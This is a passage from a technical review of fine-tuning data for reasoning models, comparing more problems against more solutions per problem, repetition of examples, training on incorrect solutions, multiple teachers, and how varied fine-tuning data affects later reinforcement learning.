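They also found that the advantage of training on approaches was concentrated on problems with several workable approaches. Among these, it grew with difficulty, measured by how often the original Qwen3-4B solved the problem in eight attempts. But some problems have several approaches that a small model can't carry out. They found 30 such problems by testing the approaches with a stronger model, and the average gain on them was 3.5 points (95% confidence interval −0.4 to 7.5). On problems where Qwen3-4B could carry out the alternatives, the average gain was 11.7 points (95% confidence interval 7.3 to 16.1).

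These gains are also measured against the weakened format model, so they probably overstate the benefit of learning several approaches. The difference between the two groups is more informative, and it suggests that alternative approaches help a student mainly when it can already use them. A developer who selects the most unusual solutions from a much stronger teacher could therefore end up with variety that the student can't use.

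## More solutions per problem or more problems

For a fixed number of solutions, a developer can use many problems with one solution each or fewer problems with several each. Using fewer problems is often easier, because the teacher only has to attempt the same problems again. To use more, the developer has to find new problems and check them for overlap with the tests.

Some experiments add solutions to the same problems and let the training set grow. These experiments can show that extra solutions help, but not whether they help as much as extra problems would. Testing that requires keeping the total number of training examples fixed, so that each extra solution takes the place of a new problem.

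### Letting the training set grow

In *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on seven sets of mathematics and programming solutions by DeepSeek-R1, ranging from 36,000 to 2.2 million solutions. The first four sets had one solution per problem. From the fifth set onwards, both the number of problems and the number of solutions per problem increased. The last set had about 383,000 problems, with an average of 5.7 solutions each.

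New problems helped early on. Adding 16,000 mathematics problems between the third and fourth versions raised accuracy by 4 points on AIME 2024 and 2 points on AIME 2025. The seventh version had about as many problems as the sixth but nearly twice as many solutions to each, and accuracy on AIME 2025 rose from 41.3% to 49.3%, a gain of 2.4 problems out of 30. With 64 attempts per problem, sampling noise accounts for less than a point of that gain.

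Liu and colleagues trained on each set until accuracy stopped improving, which took five or six epochs for the last two versions. So more passes over the sixth version probably would not have closed the gap. This is good evidence that a model can learn something from new solutions to old problems that it cannot learn from repeating the existing solutions. Liu and colleagues suggest that extra solutions expose the model to diverse reasoning paths, but don't measure how much the solutions differ.

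They also used a regression to compare the two ways of enlarging the data:

$$z = a\log_2 x + b\log_2 y + c$$

Here x is the number of problems, y is the number of solutions per problem, and z is the average accuracy on two years of AIME and two versions of LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark. They rescaled the logarithms of x and y to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The fit gave a = 4.831 for problems and b = 2.635 for solutions, with an R² of 0.989, so the formula accounts for 98.9% of the variation in accuracy between the seven models. They concluded that adding problems may have a greater impact than adding solutions per problem.

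The close fit is limited evidence for the formula, which has three adjustable parameters and only seven results to match. The two predictors also rose together. The four smallest sets all have one solution per problem, so the estimated effect of extra solutions depends on the three largest sets, which also have the most problems.

Because of the rescaling, the coefficient of 4.831 is the gain from one standard deviation in the logarithm of the number of problems, not from doubling the number. The published sizes allow a rough conversion to gains per doubling. Across the seven sets, the number of problems increased about 10.6-fold (3.4 doublings) and solutions per problem 5.7-fold (2.5 doublings). Depending on the sizes of the sets in between, doubling the problems was worth roughly 3 to 4.5 points and doubling the solutions per problem just under 3, so the advantage of new problems could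 be large or almost nothing.

Doublings are the useful unit for a developer with a fixed total, because halving the number of problems pays for twice as many solutions to each. Suppose a doubling of problems adds α points and a doubling of solutions adds β. With the total T = xy held fixed, the formula becomes

$$z = (\alpha - \beta)\log_2 x + \beta\log_2 T + c'$$

where c′ is a constant. Spreading the same total over 16,000 problems instead of 500 is five doublings, so it should add 5(α − β) points, which could be anything from zero to about nine.

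Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, also increased the number of solutions per problem. Their first two training sets cover the same mathematics problems, about 10,000 that Qwen2.5-7B had solved at least once in eight attempts during reinforcement learning. One set had a single correct solution to each problem, and the other had every correct solution the model had produced, about 39,000 in total. A third set added about 98,000 solutions with wrong answers, so that every problem had eight solutions. With about 138,000 solutions in total, it must also have included roughly 7,000 problems that the model had never solved.

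Training on one solution per problem already gave good results in mathematics. The extra solutions mainly helped on twelve tests of other kinds of reasoning, such as science questions and planning. Average accuracy on these tests rose greatly with 39,000 solutions. It rose again with the third set, catching up with the accuracy of the model trained by reinforcement learning. The added problems could account for part of that last rise. Hou and colleagues report that a separate control for the extra computation supports their conclusion.

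Part of this gain may have little to do with reasoning. In an earlier experiment with one solution per problem, a model trained on solutions from Qwen3-14B scored 1.1% on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test where random guessing scores about 10%. A score that far below chance suggests the model rarely gave an answer the grading program could read. Larger training sets could raise the average by fixing this, even if the model reasoned no better.

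### Keeping the total fixed

Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, tested the trade-off directly by varying the number of problems while keeping the total number of solution attempts at 64,000. They drew six sets of problems from a collection of about 17,000, ranging from 500 problems with 128 attempts each to 16,000 problems with four attempts each. The teacher was Qwen3-4B with its long "thinking" mode turned off. They then trained four student models on the correct solutions. The table shows average single-attempt accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks.

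| Problems × attempts | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 6.9% | 19.1% | 20.1% | 17.5% |
| 500 × 128 | 28.0% | 43.8% | 38.9% | 29.1% |
| 1,000 × 64 | 27.5% | 44.4% | 38.9% | 29.2% |
| 2,000 × 32 | 27.1% | 44.4% | 39.3% | 29.1% |
| 4,000 × 16 | 27.0% | 44.1% | 39.0% | 29.0% |
| 8,000 × 8 | 26.5% | 44.3% | 39.1% | 28.9% |
| 16,000 × 4 | 26.8% | 43.8% | 39.0% | 28.8% |

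Having 32 times as many problems made little difference. The largest gap within any column is 1.5 points, in favour of the set with the fewest problems.

The sets have only roughly equal numbers of correct solutions, because Yu and colleagues fixed the number of attempts instead. In another of their experiments with the same teacher and source of problems, 46% of attempts were correct. At that rate each set would have about 30,000 correct solutions, or 59 per problem in the set with the fewest problems and fewer than two per problem in the set with the most. The total could easily change by 5% depending on which 500 problems they happened to draw, but that is too little to hide a large effect. The mix of difficulties should also be similar, since easy problems are overrepresented to about the same degree in every set.

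A more serious concern is that all six sets may have been larger than necessary. In a separate experiment, Qwen3-1.7B scored 26.5% after training on about 22,000 correct solutions from the same teacher, almost the same as with 30,000. If the students had already learned what they could from this teacher, any division of the budget would give about the same score. Testing the same trade-off with a few thousand solutions would show whether it matters when data is scarce.

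Du, Kisačanin and colleagues (2025) ran such a test in *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation*. Their teacher, the reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview, attempted each of 50 competition problems 512 times. In each run, they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on only 50 correct solutions and tested it on 256 recent competition problems.

| Training examples | Average accuracy on one attempt | Majority vote of 64 |
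|---|---|---|
| 10 problems × 5 solutions | 21.2% | 33.2% |
| 25 problems × 2 solutions | 20.9% | 33.6% |
| 50 problems × 1 solution | 19.3% | 33.6% |

The scores again barely differ. The standard error of a single-attempt score on this test is up to 2.5 points, so a gap of 1.9 points could easily be chance. The majority-vote scores differ by one problem.

This shows that ties can occur without tens of thousands of solutions, though the student was much larger and saw every solution 50 times, because Du and colleagues trained for 50 steps with the whole dataset in each step. They call the solutions to each problem "distinct" without giving a criterion, and Yu and colleagues don't measure distinctness either. A set with 59 solutions per problem might therefore contain many approaches or many near-copies of one. Neither study directly compares training on several solutions per problem with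 training on a single solution to each of the same problems, repeated to match. The results show that extra samples can replace extra problems, but not that the samples have to differ in any particular way.

Both studies also don't show whether dividing the data differently between problems and solutions affects the range of solutions a model can produce. Yu and colleagues report only single-attempt accuracy for this comparison, while Li and colleagues found that varied solutions mainly improved pass@10. Majority voting also uses many attempts, but it can miss a correct answer that a model produces only occasionally.

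*OpenThoughts* also fixed the total in its experiments, giving every data strategy 31,600 examples. That total would allow 31,600 questions with one answer each, 7,900 with four, or 1,975 with sixteen. The pipeline removes duplicate questions before it samples several answers to each remaining one, so deduplication doesn't ensure that those answers differ.

The project's researchers say they sampled many answers per question to get more data. They concluded that this can make a dataset at least 16 times larger, and that the larger size improves performance considerably. At 16 answers per question, the final dataset of 1.2 million examples needs only about 75,000 questions. They also found that taking questions from the best one or two sources worked better than mixing eight or sixteen, so a wider range of problems does not always help, particularly if it includes worse ones.

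### Learning habits of reasoning

Yu and colleagues explain their tie with what they call the behavioural hypothesis. They argue that training on long solutions mainly teaches a model how to organise what it already knows, by breaking a problem into parts and continuing step by step, rather than teaching it new facts. If so, 60 solutions to one problem could demonstrate these habits about as well as one solution to each of 60 problems.

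Their main evidence comes from solutions with wrong answers. They sampled 16 solutions to each of 3,000 problems, which gave 22,222 correct and 25,778 incorrect ones, and trained separate students on each group. Across four students and two training losses, students trained on incorrect solutions reached 97.7% of the accuracy of those trained on correct ones, and 94.7% of their improvement over the untrained model. With the ordinary SFT loss, training on incorrect solutions lowered pass@16 by at most 1.4 points on average across the benchmarks, compared with training on correct ones.

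One of the incorrect solutions shows how this can happen. The problem is to calculate

$$\frac{8}{4}\cdot\frac{12}{8}\cdot\frac{16}{12}\cdots\frac{2008}{2004}$$

The solution correctly simplifies each factor to (k + 1)/k and writes out the product to show that most terms cancel. It starts at k = 2 instead of k = 1 and gets 503/2 instead of 502, but a student can still learn nearly everything useful from it except the answer.

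The students did not seem to learn the wrong answers. Yu and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B on the problems it had trained on, and its score had risen by 21.5 points after training on incorrect solutions and by 23.3 points after training on correct ones. They also trained two larger students only on problems that each could already solve in at least seven of eight attempts. One student had 444 such problems and the other had 643, with many solutions to each. The students improved about as much as with 3,000 random problems, so learning the answers to new problems can't explain most of the gain.

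Du and colleagues obtained similar results. Their student scored 21.2% after training on 50 incorrect solutions and 19.3% after training on 50 correct ones. Training on experienced competitors' solutions to the same 50 problems gave scores of only 3.9% to 5.5%, even after several rounds of revision to make the writers' thinking explicit. Who wrote the solutions mattered far more than whether the answers were right or how many problems they covered. Du and colleagues suspect that the human-written solutions did badly partly because the competitors wrote in different styles. If they are right, some kinds of variety can make a small training set harder to learn from.

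Correctness can still matter despite these results. With the ordinary loss, Llama-3.1-8B scored 29.2% after training on correct solutions and 26.7% after training on incorrect ones. Yu and colleagues point out that their incorrect solutions come from a capable teacher, so many contain only a small mistake. The incorrect set was also larger and must have given more weight to hard problems. Either difference could have offset some of the harm from the errors.

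If the hypothesis is right, there is less reason to select distinct correct solutions. Verifying the final answers would matter less than most pipeline designers assume, and a second mathematical approach would have little special value if it showed the same habits as the first. A solution that takes a different route, such as checking a result or abandoning a failed idea, would be a better addition. But even that may be unnecessary if every solution from a reasoning model already shows these habits.

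The hypothesis fits long solutions better than the short ones of 2023. Yuan and colleagues sampled solutions from models much like the students. These solutions probably demonstrated few habits that the human-written ones lacked, yet they raised accuracy by about five points. New calculations may have mattered more than habits in that case. The hypothesis also explains little about performance over many attempts, where a student needs several methods as well as good habits.

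### Repeating the same solutions

If a small number of demonstrations can teach a habit, repeating them might work as well as adding new ones. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) found that repeating examples worked much better than using more of them for the same amount of training. They gave each model 51,200 updates of one example each, such as one pass over 51,200 examples or 128 passes over 400. The table shows average accuracy on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions. Token accuracy is the share of tokens in the training solutions that match the model's top prediction.

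| Epochs × examples | Olmo3-7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B | Token accuracy, Olmo3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 51,200 | 17.2% | 15.0% | 8.4% | 75.7% |
| 4 × 12,800 | 27.6% | 25.4% | 21.8% | 84.1% |
| 8 × 6,400 | 36.5% | 33.4% | 29.1% | 92.2% |
| 16 × 3,200 | 38.5% | 37.6% | 25.7% | 98.0% |
| 32 × 1,600 | 38.8% | 36.2% | 22.9% | 100.0% |
| 128 × 400 | 38.4% | 30.4% | 12.4% | 100.0% |

Olmo3-7B more than doubled its accuracy when it trained for 16 epochs on one sixteenth of the examples. The average share of problems it solved in at least one of several attempts also rose, from 40.1% to 68.5%. The gains ended around when each model had memorised its training solutions, and further repetition made the Qwen models worse. Kopiczko and colleagues therefore recommend adding epochs until token accuracy approaches 100%.

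Much of the difference comes from whether the models finish their solutions. Olmo3-7B finished only 24% of its attempts after one epoch, compared with about 89% after 32 epochs. The rest hit the 30,000-token limit. A model that finishes 24% of its attempts can hardly score above 24%, however well it reasons. Long solutions teach a model when to stop, among other habits, but one pass over 51,200 different examples was apparently not enough. Kopiczko and colleagues do not claim to fully explain the difference.

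In the 2023 experiments, by contrast, extra epochs on a quarter of GSM8K's human-written solutions made every model worse. Those solutions were only a few sentences long, so the models probably learned the format quickly and then mainly memorised the solutions in further passes.

The result differs from that of Liu and colleagues because this experiment limited the number of updates. Under that limit, each new example replaces a repeat that would still have helped the model. Liu and colleagues trained on each set until the gains ran out, so adding solutions didn't reduce repetition, and their models kept improving as the training set grew to 2.2 million solutions.

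Kopiczko and colleagues' own results agree with this. In a separate experiment with mathematics solutions from Qwen3-8B, Olmo3-7B trained for 16 epochs scored 26.1% with 400 examples and 35.5% with 1,600. New examples helped once the model had repeated each one enough. With a much weaker teacher, Qwen3-0.6B, the same increase in examples raised accuracy only from 20.6% to 20.8%. The value of more data therefore depends on how much the model can still learn from the teacher.

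Kopiczko and colleagues also compared training on correct and incorrect solutions from Qwen3-8B. After 16 epochs on 400 examples, the model trained on incorrect solutions scored higher on AIME 2024 (40.0% vs. 37.3%) and GPQA (29.3% vs. 23.4%), but lower on AIME 2025 (33.3% vs. 34.2%). The researchers suggest that incorrect solutions may help because they come from harder problems.

Developers choosing between repetition and variety lack a comparison between repeating one solution to a problem and training on several different ones for the same number of updates. Kopiczko and colleagues' larger sets add new examples generally, not new solutions to the same problems. The closest evidence comes from Liu and colleagues' last two versions, where doubling the solutions per problem helped after repetition had stopped helping. But the larger set also received about twice as many updates, and the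 comparison doesn't show how different the solutions need to be.

### Rare methods in larger sets

Hou and colleagues offer a different explanation for why more solutions help. They think a larger sample includes more of the methods a teacher rarely uses, and that some of these methods are useful outside mathematics. If so, a second approach to a problem would have a value that it doesn't have under the behavioural hypothesis.

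To test this, Hou and colleagues made training sets with one, two, four and eight solutions per problem and used a language model, Qwen3-32B, to label the methods in each solution, which gave 138 methods in all. They counted a method as covered if it appeared at least 100 times in a set, and defined the rarest 20% of methods as tail methods. Larger sets covered more tail methods, and student models trained on those sets used tail methods more often on MMLU-Pro and answered more questions correctly with them.

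Coverage increases partly because of the threshold. The largest set has about 138,000 solutions and the smallest about an eighth as many. A method found in 0.3% of solutions would appear about 50 times in the smallest set and 400 times in the largest, so it would count as covered only in the largest set, although it is equally common in both. Copying every solution in the smallest set eight times would have the same effect. The students' greater use of rare methods is better evidence, but they may have used them more because they had learned to write fuller and more readable solutions. A stronger test would be to replace the rare methods in the largest set with common ones and train again.

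Hou and colleagues support their explanation with a proof about a very simple transformer. In their model, each question has K valid methods, one common and the rest rare, and a new question may require any one of them. As K grows, SFT becomes almost perfectly accurate on new questions if each method they require makes up at least 1/log K of the training solutions. If each makes up 1/K or less, accuracy is at most one half. With 100 methods, these thresholds are about 22% and 1%.

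The thresholds depend on a method's share of the data, not on how many times it appears. Drawing more solutions from the same teacher doesn't change that share on average, but deduplicating by method or prompting for the rare method can raise it.

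## Effects after reinforcement learning

Rare methods in the training data may matter more if the model later trains on its own attempts. In reinforcement learning (RL) with verifiable rewards, an automatic check rewards each attempt that reaches the correct answer, which makes the model more likely to produce similar attempts. The model must produce a correct solution before RL can reinforce it. Varied fine-tuning data might therefore help by enabling the model to solve more problems at least occasionally before RL begins.

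### When a group of attempts carries no signal

In a common method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the model makes a group of G attempts at each problem. Each attempt earns a reward r of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The program then scores attempt g against the rest of its group:

$$\hat{A}_g = \frac{r_g - \bar{r}}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the group's average reward and std(r) is its standard deviation. Training makes attempts with positive scores more likely and attempts with negative scores less likely. If one attempt in eight succeeds, it scores 2.65 and each failure scores −0.38. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the answers.

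A problem therefore helps only when its group is mixed. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of a mixed group is

$$1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$$

With eight attempts, the chance of a mixed group, one with both correct and incorrect solutions, is about 99% at a success rate of p = 0.5, 94% at p = 0.3, 15% at p = 0.02 and zero at p = 0. A drop in the success rate from 50% to 30% therefore hardly changes how often the model can learn from a problem, but a drop from 2% to zero means it can't learn from the problem at all. If p stays at 2% and the problem comes up ten times, the chance of at least one mixed group is about 80%.

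Average accuracy can hide this difference. Suppose one model always solves problem A and never solves problem B, while another solves each of them half the time. Both have a pass@1 of 0.5, but the first never produces a mixed group and the second almost always does.

Developers have other ways to get more mixed groups. In the later stages of training AceReason-Nemotron 1.1, Liu and colleagues removed most problems that the model solved on every attempt. They also compared sampling temperatures for the second stage of RL. Training at 0.6 in that stage gave 52.4% accuracy on AIME 2025, while training at 0.85 gave 56.8%. Neither method helps much with a problem the model has almost no chance of solving.

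### Varied and similar solutions from one pool

In September 2026, Zhang and colleagues tested whether varied fine-tuning data leads to better results after RL. They used their route fingerprints to select two sets of equal size from the same pool of solutions, one with widely spread routes and the other with the solutions closest to the average fingerprint. They fine-tuned one copy of a student model on each set, gave both copies the same RL, and compared them after the same number of steps.

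The main experiment used RLVE, a collection of puzzle environments in which programs generate the problems and check the answers. OLMo3-7B, an open model, was first fine-tuned on 50,000 solutions from 64 environments. RL then used all 384 environments and harder puzzles, and the test included puzzles harder than any in training.

On the environments absent from fine-tuning, the model trained on varied routes had a pass@8 16.9 points higher than the model trained on similar routes. RL had included those environments, so they were not entirely new to either model. Across the whole test of 5,682 questions, the varied model solved 1,133 that the similar model missed, while the similar model solved 53 that the varied model missed. The varied model also solved 95.67% of the questions the similar model solved. Together, these figures imply that the varied model solved about 2,300 questions and the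 similar model about 1,220.

The advantage appeared in other experiments too, though its size varied:

| Test after RL | Student | Solutions in each set | Measure | Gain from varied routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLVE, environments absent from SFT | OLMo3-7B | 50,000 | pass@8 | 16.9 points |
| RLVE, at each of 15 difficulty levels | Qwen3-4B-Base | 200,000 | pass@32 or pass@64 | 3.4 to 10.4 points |
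| Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle | OLMo3-7B | 86,792 | pass@64 | 22.2 points |
| OMEGA mathematics | OLMo3-7B | 50,000 | pass@64 | 6.0 points |
| Ten mathematics competitions | Qwen3-4B-Base | 10,000 to 50,000 | pass@8 | 3.39 to 6.17 points |

In the competition experiment, Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 wrote every candidate solution, so the gains at three training set sizes can't come from mixing solutions from different teacher models.

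In the RLVE experiment, the similar set may have covered fewer kinds of puzzle than the varied set, because it came from one dense region of the whole RLVE pool and puzzles of the same kind probably lead to similar routes. This weakens the RLVE result. The Sokoban result largely avoids the problem because all the solutions are for the same kind of puzzle, and the varied model still solved 53.6% of the test boards, compared with 31.4% for the similar model. The two Sokoban sets could still differ in other ways, such as board difficulty or solution length.

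Zhang and colleagues trained only one model for each condition in these comparisons, so an unusually good or bad training run could have contributed to the split of 1,133 to 53. Chance in sampling the answers can't explain a split that large over thousands of test questions. Because the advantage appeared across different students and tasks, chance is unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

The experiments don't establish that variety matters more after RL than before it. To test that, researchers would have to measure the gap between the two models before and after RL. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the varied model's lead at the end of RL doesn't prove that it improved more during RL.

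### The gain over ordinary selection

The similar sets are deliberately narrow, so a comparison with random selection is a better guide to how much a developer would gain.

Zhang and colleagues selected 100,000 solutions from each of three public collections: OpenThoughts3, INTELLECT-3 and Nemotron-Cascade 2. They compared their method with random selection and up to four other methods, and tested the models after 64 steps of RL. Their method had the highest mean pass@1 and pass@8 scores every time, beating the other methods, including random selection, by between 1.2% and 10.8% in relative terms. If another method's model scored 50%, theirs would score between 50.6% and 55.4%.

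The wins are not independent, because the same trained model is compared with every alternative on a given collection. There were five alternatives on OpenThoughts3, four on INTELLECT-3 and three on Nemotron-Cascade 2. If the selection method made no difference, a given method would come first on all three with a probability of 1/6 × 1/5 × 1/4, or about 0.8%, so the three first places are fairly good evidence that the method has some advantage. The evidence is weaker against random selection alone, because three wins out of three would happen by chance one time in eight.

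The gaps between models trained on varied and similar sets from these collections were larger, at 4.9 to 18.5 points of average accuracy in mathematics. But Zhang and colleagues measured these gaps after only 8 or 16 steps of RL, so they may mostly reflect differences from fine-tuning. On a few tests outside mathematics, the models trained on varied sets did worse. With solutions from INTELLECT-3, pass@4 on the puzzle suite Enigmata was 1.75% for the varied model and 6.00% for the similar one.

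### Whether variety creates more mixed groups

Zhang and colleagues suggest that varied solutions help because the student starts RL with more problems that it solves on some attempts but not others. They checked this with two OLMo3-7B models, one fine-tuned on 100,000 varied solutions and the other on 100,000 similar ones. Before RL, each model attempted 64 mathematics problems eight times each. Although its average accuracy was slightly lower, the model trained on varied solutions had mixed results on 54.7% of the problems, compared with 46.9% for the other model.

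The explanation predicts this pattern, but the difference is only five problems (35 versus 30). Before any fine-tuning, OLMo3-7B had mixed results on 33. With 64 problems, each percentage has a standard error of about 6 points, so the gap could easily be chance. The two RLVE models showed the same pattern before RL, which makes the explanation more plausible.

If the percentages are accurate, a batch of 128 problems would contain about 70 mixed groups for the varied model and 60 for the similar one. Training the similar model for about a sixth longer would give it as many mixed groups. Any lasting advantage would therefore have to come from which problems produce mixed groups, particularly those the similar model almost never solves. As future work, Zhang and colleagues propose testing this directly by giving both models the same number of mixed groups during RL and checking whether the gap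 disappears.

### From one teacher to twelve

Before selecting solution routes directly, Zhang and colleagues used the number of teacher models as a rough proxy for variety. They varied that number from one to twelve while keeping the number of training solutions fixed.

The experiment closest to training on several distinct solutions per problem fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B on twelve correct solutions to each puzzle. After RL, the model's pass@64 on 125 Enigmata problems was 35.2% when twelve teachers had each written one solution and 28.0% when one teacher had written all twelve, a difference of nine problems. RL without prior fine-tuning gave 12.8%.

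Adding teachers also helped more than adding kinds of puzzle. With Qwen3-4B-Base, using twelve teachers instead of one raised pass@64 on Enigmata by about 18 points. With the number of teachers fixed, using solutions from 399 puzzle environments instead of 16 raised it by at most 6.4 points, and by less than half a point with twelve teachers.

These students had trained on puzzle solutions, but the advantage of several teachers carried over to mathematics. After fine-tuning on solutions from 16 puzzle environments and 200 steps of RL on mathematics problems, Qwen3-4B-Base had these scores:

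| Test | pass@1, 1 teacher | pass@1, 12 teachers | pass@64, 1 teacher | pass@64, 12 teachers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 34% | 65% | 81% | 83% |
| Minerva (272 problems) | 14% | 27% | 54% | 65% |
| AIME 2024 | 16% | 22% | 43% | 50% |
| AIME 2025 | 9.5% | 17% | 43% | 53% |

On MATH-500, using twelve teachers instead of one nearly doubled pass@1 but barely changed pass@64. The model with one teacher could already solve most of these problems within 64 attempts, but much less reliably. If the extra teachers had mainly helped it solve new problems, pass@64 should have risen more.

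One possible reason is the choice of teacher, since the single teacher was always DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. If its style suited small students badly, adding any other teacher would have helped. Its solutions may also have been too long for students limited to 8,192 tokens per answer. With a limit of 32,768 tokens, students with twelve teachers still did better than students with one in 15 of 16 comparisons. The exception was AIME 2024 in the 16-environment setting, where the student with one teacher solved 16 of the 30 problems within 64 attempts and the student with twelve solved 14.

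Results for intermediate numbers of teachers also suggest that which teachers are used matters, so the number of teachers is a poor measure of useful variety. After fine-tuning on puzzles and RL on other reasoning tasks, Qwen3-1.7B averaged 30.36% on mathematics pass@1 with two teachers and 21.48% with five. Its pass@64 was 59.04% with two and 55.32% with five. All the students with more than one teacher did better on pass@1 than the student with one. On OMEGA, pass@64 peaked at two teachers in one setting and four in another.

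Some evidence suggests that the choice of single teacher does not explain the whole difference. On Enigmata, using twelve teachers also worked better than using Qwen3-14B alone. The competition experiment is stronger evidence, because selecting varied solutions helped even when one model had written all the candidates.

### When RL closes the gap

RL can also reduce differences that fine-tuning creates. Liu and colleagues applied the same mathematics RL to student models fine-tuned on the fifth and seventh versions of their data, the seventh having more problems and more solutions per problem. Before RL, the model trained on the seventh version scored 6.6 points higher on AIME 2024. After RL, the gap was 1.6 points, or about half a problem out of 30.

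The gap also narrowed on AIME 2025, and on the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench it fell from 5.5 to 1.6 points. But DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, another model that had learned from R1's solutions, still finished well behind the seventh-version student on AIME 2025 after the same training.

RL may close some gaps between students and not others because a gap can reflect either average accuracy or problem coverage. Suppose the better student solves a problem half the time and the weaker one solves it 30% of the time. Almost every group of attempts that either student samples will contain both correct and incorrect answers, so RL can raise both success rates until the gap nearly disappears. If the weaker student has no chance of solving the problem, RL can't raise its success rate directly. More data of the same kind may mainly make a student more reliable, while more varied data may let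 it solve new problems.

Coverage at a limited number of attempts is not the same as an absolute limit, though. In an illustrative model, Zhang and colleagues write the gap between two students' chances of solving a problem within k attempts as

$$(1-p_S)^k - (1-p_D)^k$$

where $p_S$ and $p_D$ are the success rates of the students trained on similar and diverse solutions. With rates of 2% and 5%, the gap is 3 points with one attempt, 19 points with eight and 33 points with 30, then falls to 24 points with 64. A large gap in pass@8 can thus come from problems that both students sometimes solve, and enough RL might close it.

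Liu and colleagues' pass@k results are also evidence against a simple division between accuracy and coverage. RL improved the weaker student more on both pass@1 and pass@k, so it seems to have narrowed the coverage gap too. In the final AceReason model, RL raised AIME 2025 pass@k by 8.3 points at eight attempts but only 1.2 points at 128. On a recent version of LiveCodeBench, the gain was still about 5 points at 128 attempts.

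Gaps in accuracy did not always disappear in Zhang and colleagues' experiments. After 200 steps of RL, the MATH-500 students with one teacher and with twelve still differed by 31 points on pass@1, although their coverage was nearly equal.

The amount of RL may be just as important. Most of Zhang and colleagues' direct comparisons of varied with similar solutions used 75 steps or fewer, whereas Liu and colleagues tested at least 1,200 steps for the first of several stages. Longer training gives a weaker student more chances to find rare solutions, so some of the advantages of varied data might shrink with more RL. However, the Enigmata advantage from using twelve teachers remained after 500 to 750 steps.

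The two studies also changed different things. Liu and colleagues increased the number of problems and solutions while keeping R1 as the teacher. They didn't select for different routes, so the narrowing gap doesn't contradict Zhang and colleagues' result. But the narrowing gap does mean that a better score after fine-tuning doesn't reliably predict how much better a model will be after RL.

### Distinct solutions before and after training

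*RL Squeezes, SFT Expands* (Matsutani, Takashiro and colleagues, 2025) counts how many different solutions a model produces before and after each of the two stages. It compares public base models of 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters with versions trained with RL, with SFT on solutions from a reasoning model, or with SFT followed by RL.

Each model made 256 attempts at every problem in three mathematics competitions. Matsutani and colleagues measured the similarity of two attempts by the overlap between their short character sequences. They grouped attempts whose similarity exceeded a threshold and treated each group as one distinct solution, counting the groups of correct and incorrect attempts separately.

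SFT generally increased the number of distinct correct solutions but left many distinct incorrect ones. RL greatly reduced the number of distinct incorrect solutions. Matsutani and colleagues argue that these two effects explain why developers use SFT first and RL second. They found a similar pattern on programming problems, and also when they changed the threshold or used another measure of text overlap.

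Changes in accuracy could explain part of this pattern, because a model that succeeds more often produces more correct attempts to count and fewer incorrect ones. SFT also made the solutions much longer, which could change how similar their text looks. The effect of RL on correct solutions is harder to explain this way, because RL usually reduced the number of distinct correct solutions even when it raised accuracy. The model must therefore have been concentrating on fewer of them.

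A model can produce fewer distinct solutions to each problem without solving fewer problems, because it needs only one correct solution to each. This explains how RL could raise pass@k in Liu and colleagues' experiments while narrowing the range of solutions. RL also does not necessarily remove the differences that fine-tuning creates. In Zhang and colleagues' RLVE experiments, a Qwen3-4B student still wrote more varied correct solutions after 75 steps of RL if its fine-tuning data had been varied. The average bigram distance between the openings of its correct solutions was 0.74 with varied data and 0.64 with similar data. The gap was smaller over the first 512 words, at 0.82 compared with 0.77. Both measurements compare the wording of the solutions rather than their methods.

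The main SFT models in *RL Squeezes, SFT Expands* were trained on several solutions per problem, so Matsutani and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment, fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on the public dataset s1K-1.1, with one solution per problem. They report that the number of distinct correct solutions increased here too, which is the paper's most important result for choosing training data.

A model can therefore learn to produce more varied solutions without training on several solutions to the same problem. For example, it can learn to work backwards from the solution to one problem and to divide into cases from the solution to another, then try both methods on a third. But the experiment doesn't test whether several solutions per problem would have increased variety further, because the two kinds of SFT model also differed in their training data.

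Zhang and colleagues selected routes from large pools instead of choosing a varied group for each problem, and their results fit the idea that variety across the whole training set can be enough. In one pair of RLVE sets, the varied set had about half as many problems with more than one solution as the similar set, yet it led to better results after RL. Extra solutions to old problems may be useful mainly as a convenient source of new routes, with no special benefit from seeing two routes to the same problem.
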